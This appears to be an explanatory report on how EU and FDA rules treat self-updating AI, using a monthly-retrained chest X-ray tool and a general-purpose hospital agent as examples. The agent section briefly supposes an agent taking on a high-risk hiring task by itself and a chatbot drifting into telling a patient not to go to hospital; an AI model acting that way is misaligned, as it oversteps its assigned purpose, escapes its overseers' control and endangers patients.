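An airline that wants a system to learn from its flights can still collect data, have the manufacturer retrain the model on the ground, and wait for approval of the new version. Improvements arrive more slowly, but every aircraft with that version behaves the same way, so pilots can learn from one another's experience.

### A diagnostic aid that retrains every month

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays, and the approved version finds 90% of cases. At each hospital, the software retrains every month on local X-rays, tests the new version and installs it if it passes. The FAA's approach would require a new approval for each update. EU and US rules could allow the updates without one if the company plans carefully.

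The company would tell the FDA that the model's weights will change while the disease, age group and types of X-ray machine stay the same, and that copies at different hospitals will diverge. It would put the same limits and the expected range of performance into the technical documentation for the EU, and an independent body would assess them along with the rest of the device. The company could not rely on the AI Act's exemption alone, because medical-device law has its own rules on significant changes.

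If the test allows each version's detection rate for collapsed lungs to be one percentage point lower than the last version's, the rate could fall from 90% to 78% in a year without any version failing. The company should therefore compare every version with the one that regulators approved, which would also address CERRE's concern about small updates that add up.

Larger tests also measure performance more precisely. With 1,000 confirmed cases, the company can measure a 90% success rate to within about two percentage points. A hospital that sees 20 collapsed lungs a month can measure it only to within about 13 points using one month's cases. A large shared test set can reveal a general decline but may not represent local patients, so the company also needs local cases collected over many months.

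Local data also create the feedback loop that Article 15 addresses. If the software misses a collapsed lung and a doctor accepts its result, the X-ray enters next month's training data as healthy. The next version then learns to miss similar cases, and may score better on tests that use the same faulty records. To prevent this, a second doctor could read a sample of X-rays without seeing the software's results.

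| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within tested limits | Exempt if the provider set it out in advance and the assessment covered it | Can go into the plan |
| A new model of X-ray machine | Exempt only if foreseen; otherwise depends on its effect on compliance | Can go into the plan if specified and tested |
| Looking for tuberculosis as well | New purpose, so new assessment | Normally a new application |
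| Ordering further scans without a doctor | Probably substantial | Normally a new application |
| Supplier replaces an underlying general model | Unsettled unless foreseen | Open question in the 2026 discussion paper |

If the hospital's own staff switched the software to children's X-rays, the hospital could become the provider under EU law and need a new assessment. In the United States, a new version or model needs a new device identifier, according to Mondaq. If every retrained copy counted as a new version, there would be 1,200 new identifiers a year across 100 hospitals.

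### Why open-ended agents fit badly

Now suppose the hospital gives its staff a general-purpose agent that reads documents, uses other software and saves notes about what worked. Regulators can tell when a change to the X-ray software goes too far because that software has an approved purpose and a measured success rate, but the agent may have neither. CERRE points out that the rules on substantial modification rely on comparing a system with an assessed starting point, which general-purpose systems usually lack.

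The agent's purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A manager might ask it to summarise job applications, then to compare the applicants, and finally to suggest whom to interview. Under Article 25, someone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. That rule works when a company deliberately builds a recruiting tool. It is harder to apply when staff gradually start using the agent for something new, and harder still when the agent takes on such a task by itself while pursuing a broader goal. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to that last case and asks for guidance on who would be responsible.

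The FDA faces a similar problem with chatbots, whose advice can change during a conversation. A chatbot may start with general information about chest pain and, ten messages later, tell a patient not to go to hospital. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is asking about conversations that become more directive as they continue. The agency is also asking whether agents that use other software and take several steps with little human review need extra evaluation.

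A change plan for such an agent would have to describe what the agent may learn, but a saved note can contain almost anything. The developer can make part of the agent suitable for advance approval by restricting what it remembers and does. For instance, the agent could remember a doctor's preferred report length and units of measurement but no clinical rules, use only a fixed list of tools, and use new skills only after they pass a set of tests. The developer would still have to test or review every note that influences diagnosis or treatment.
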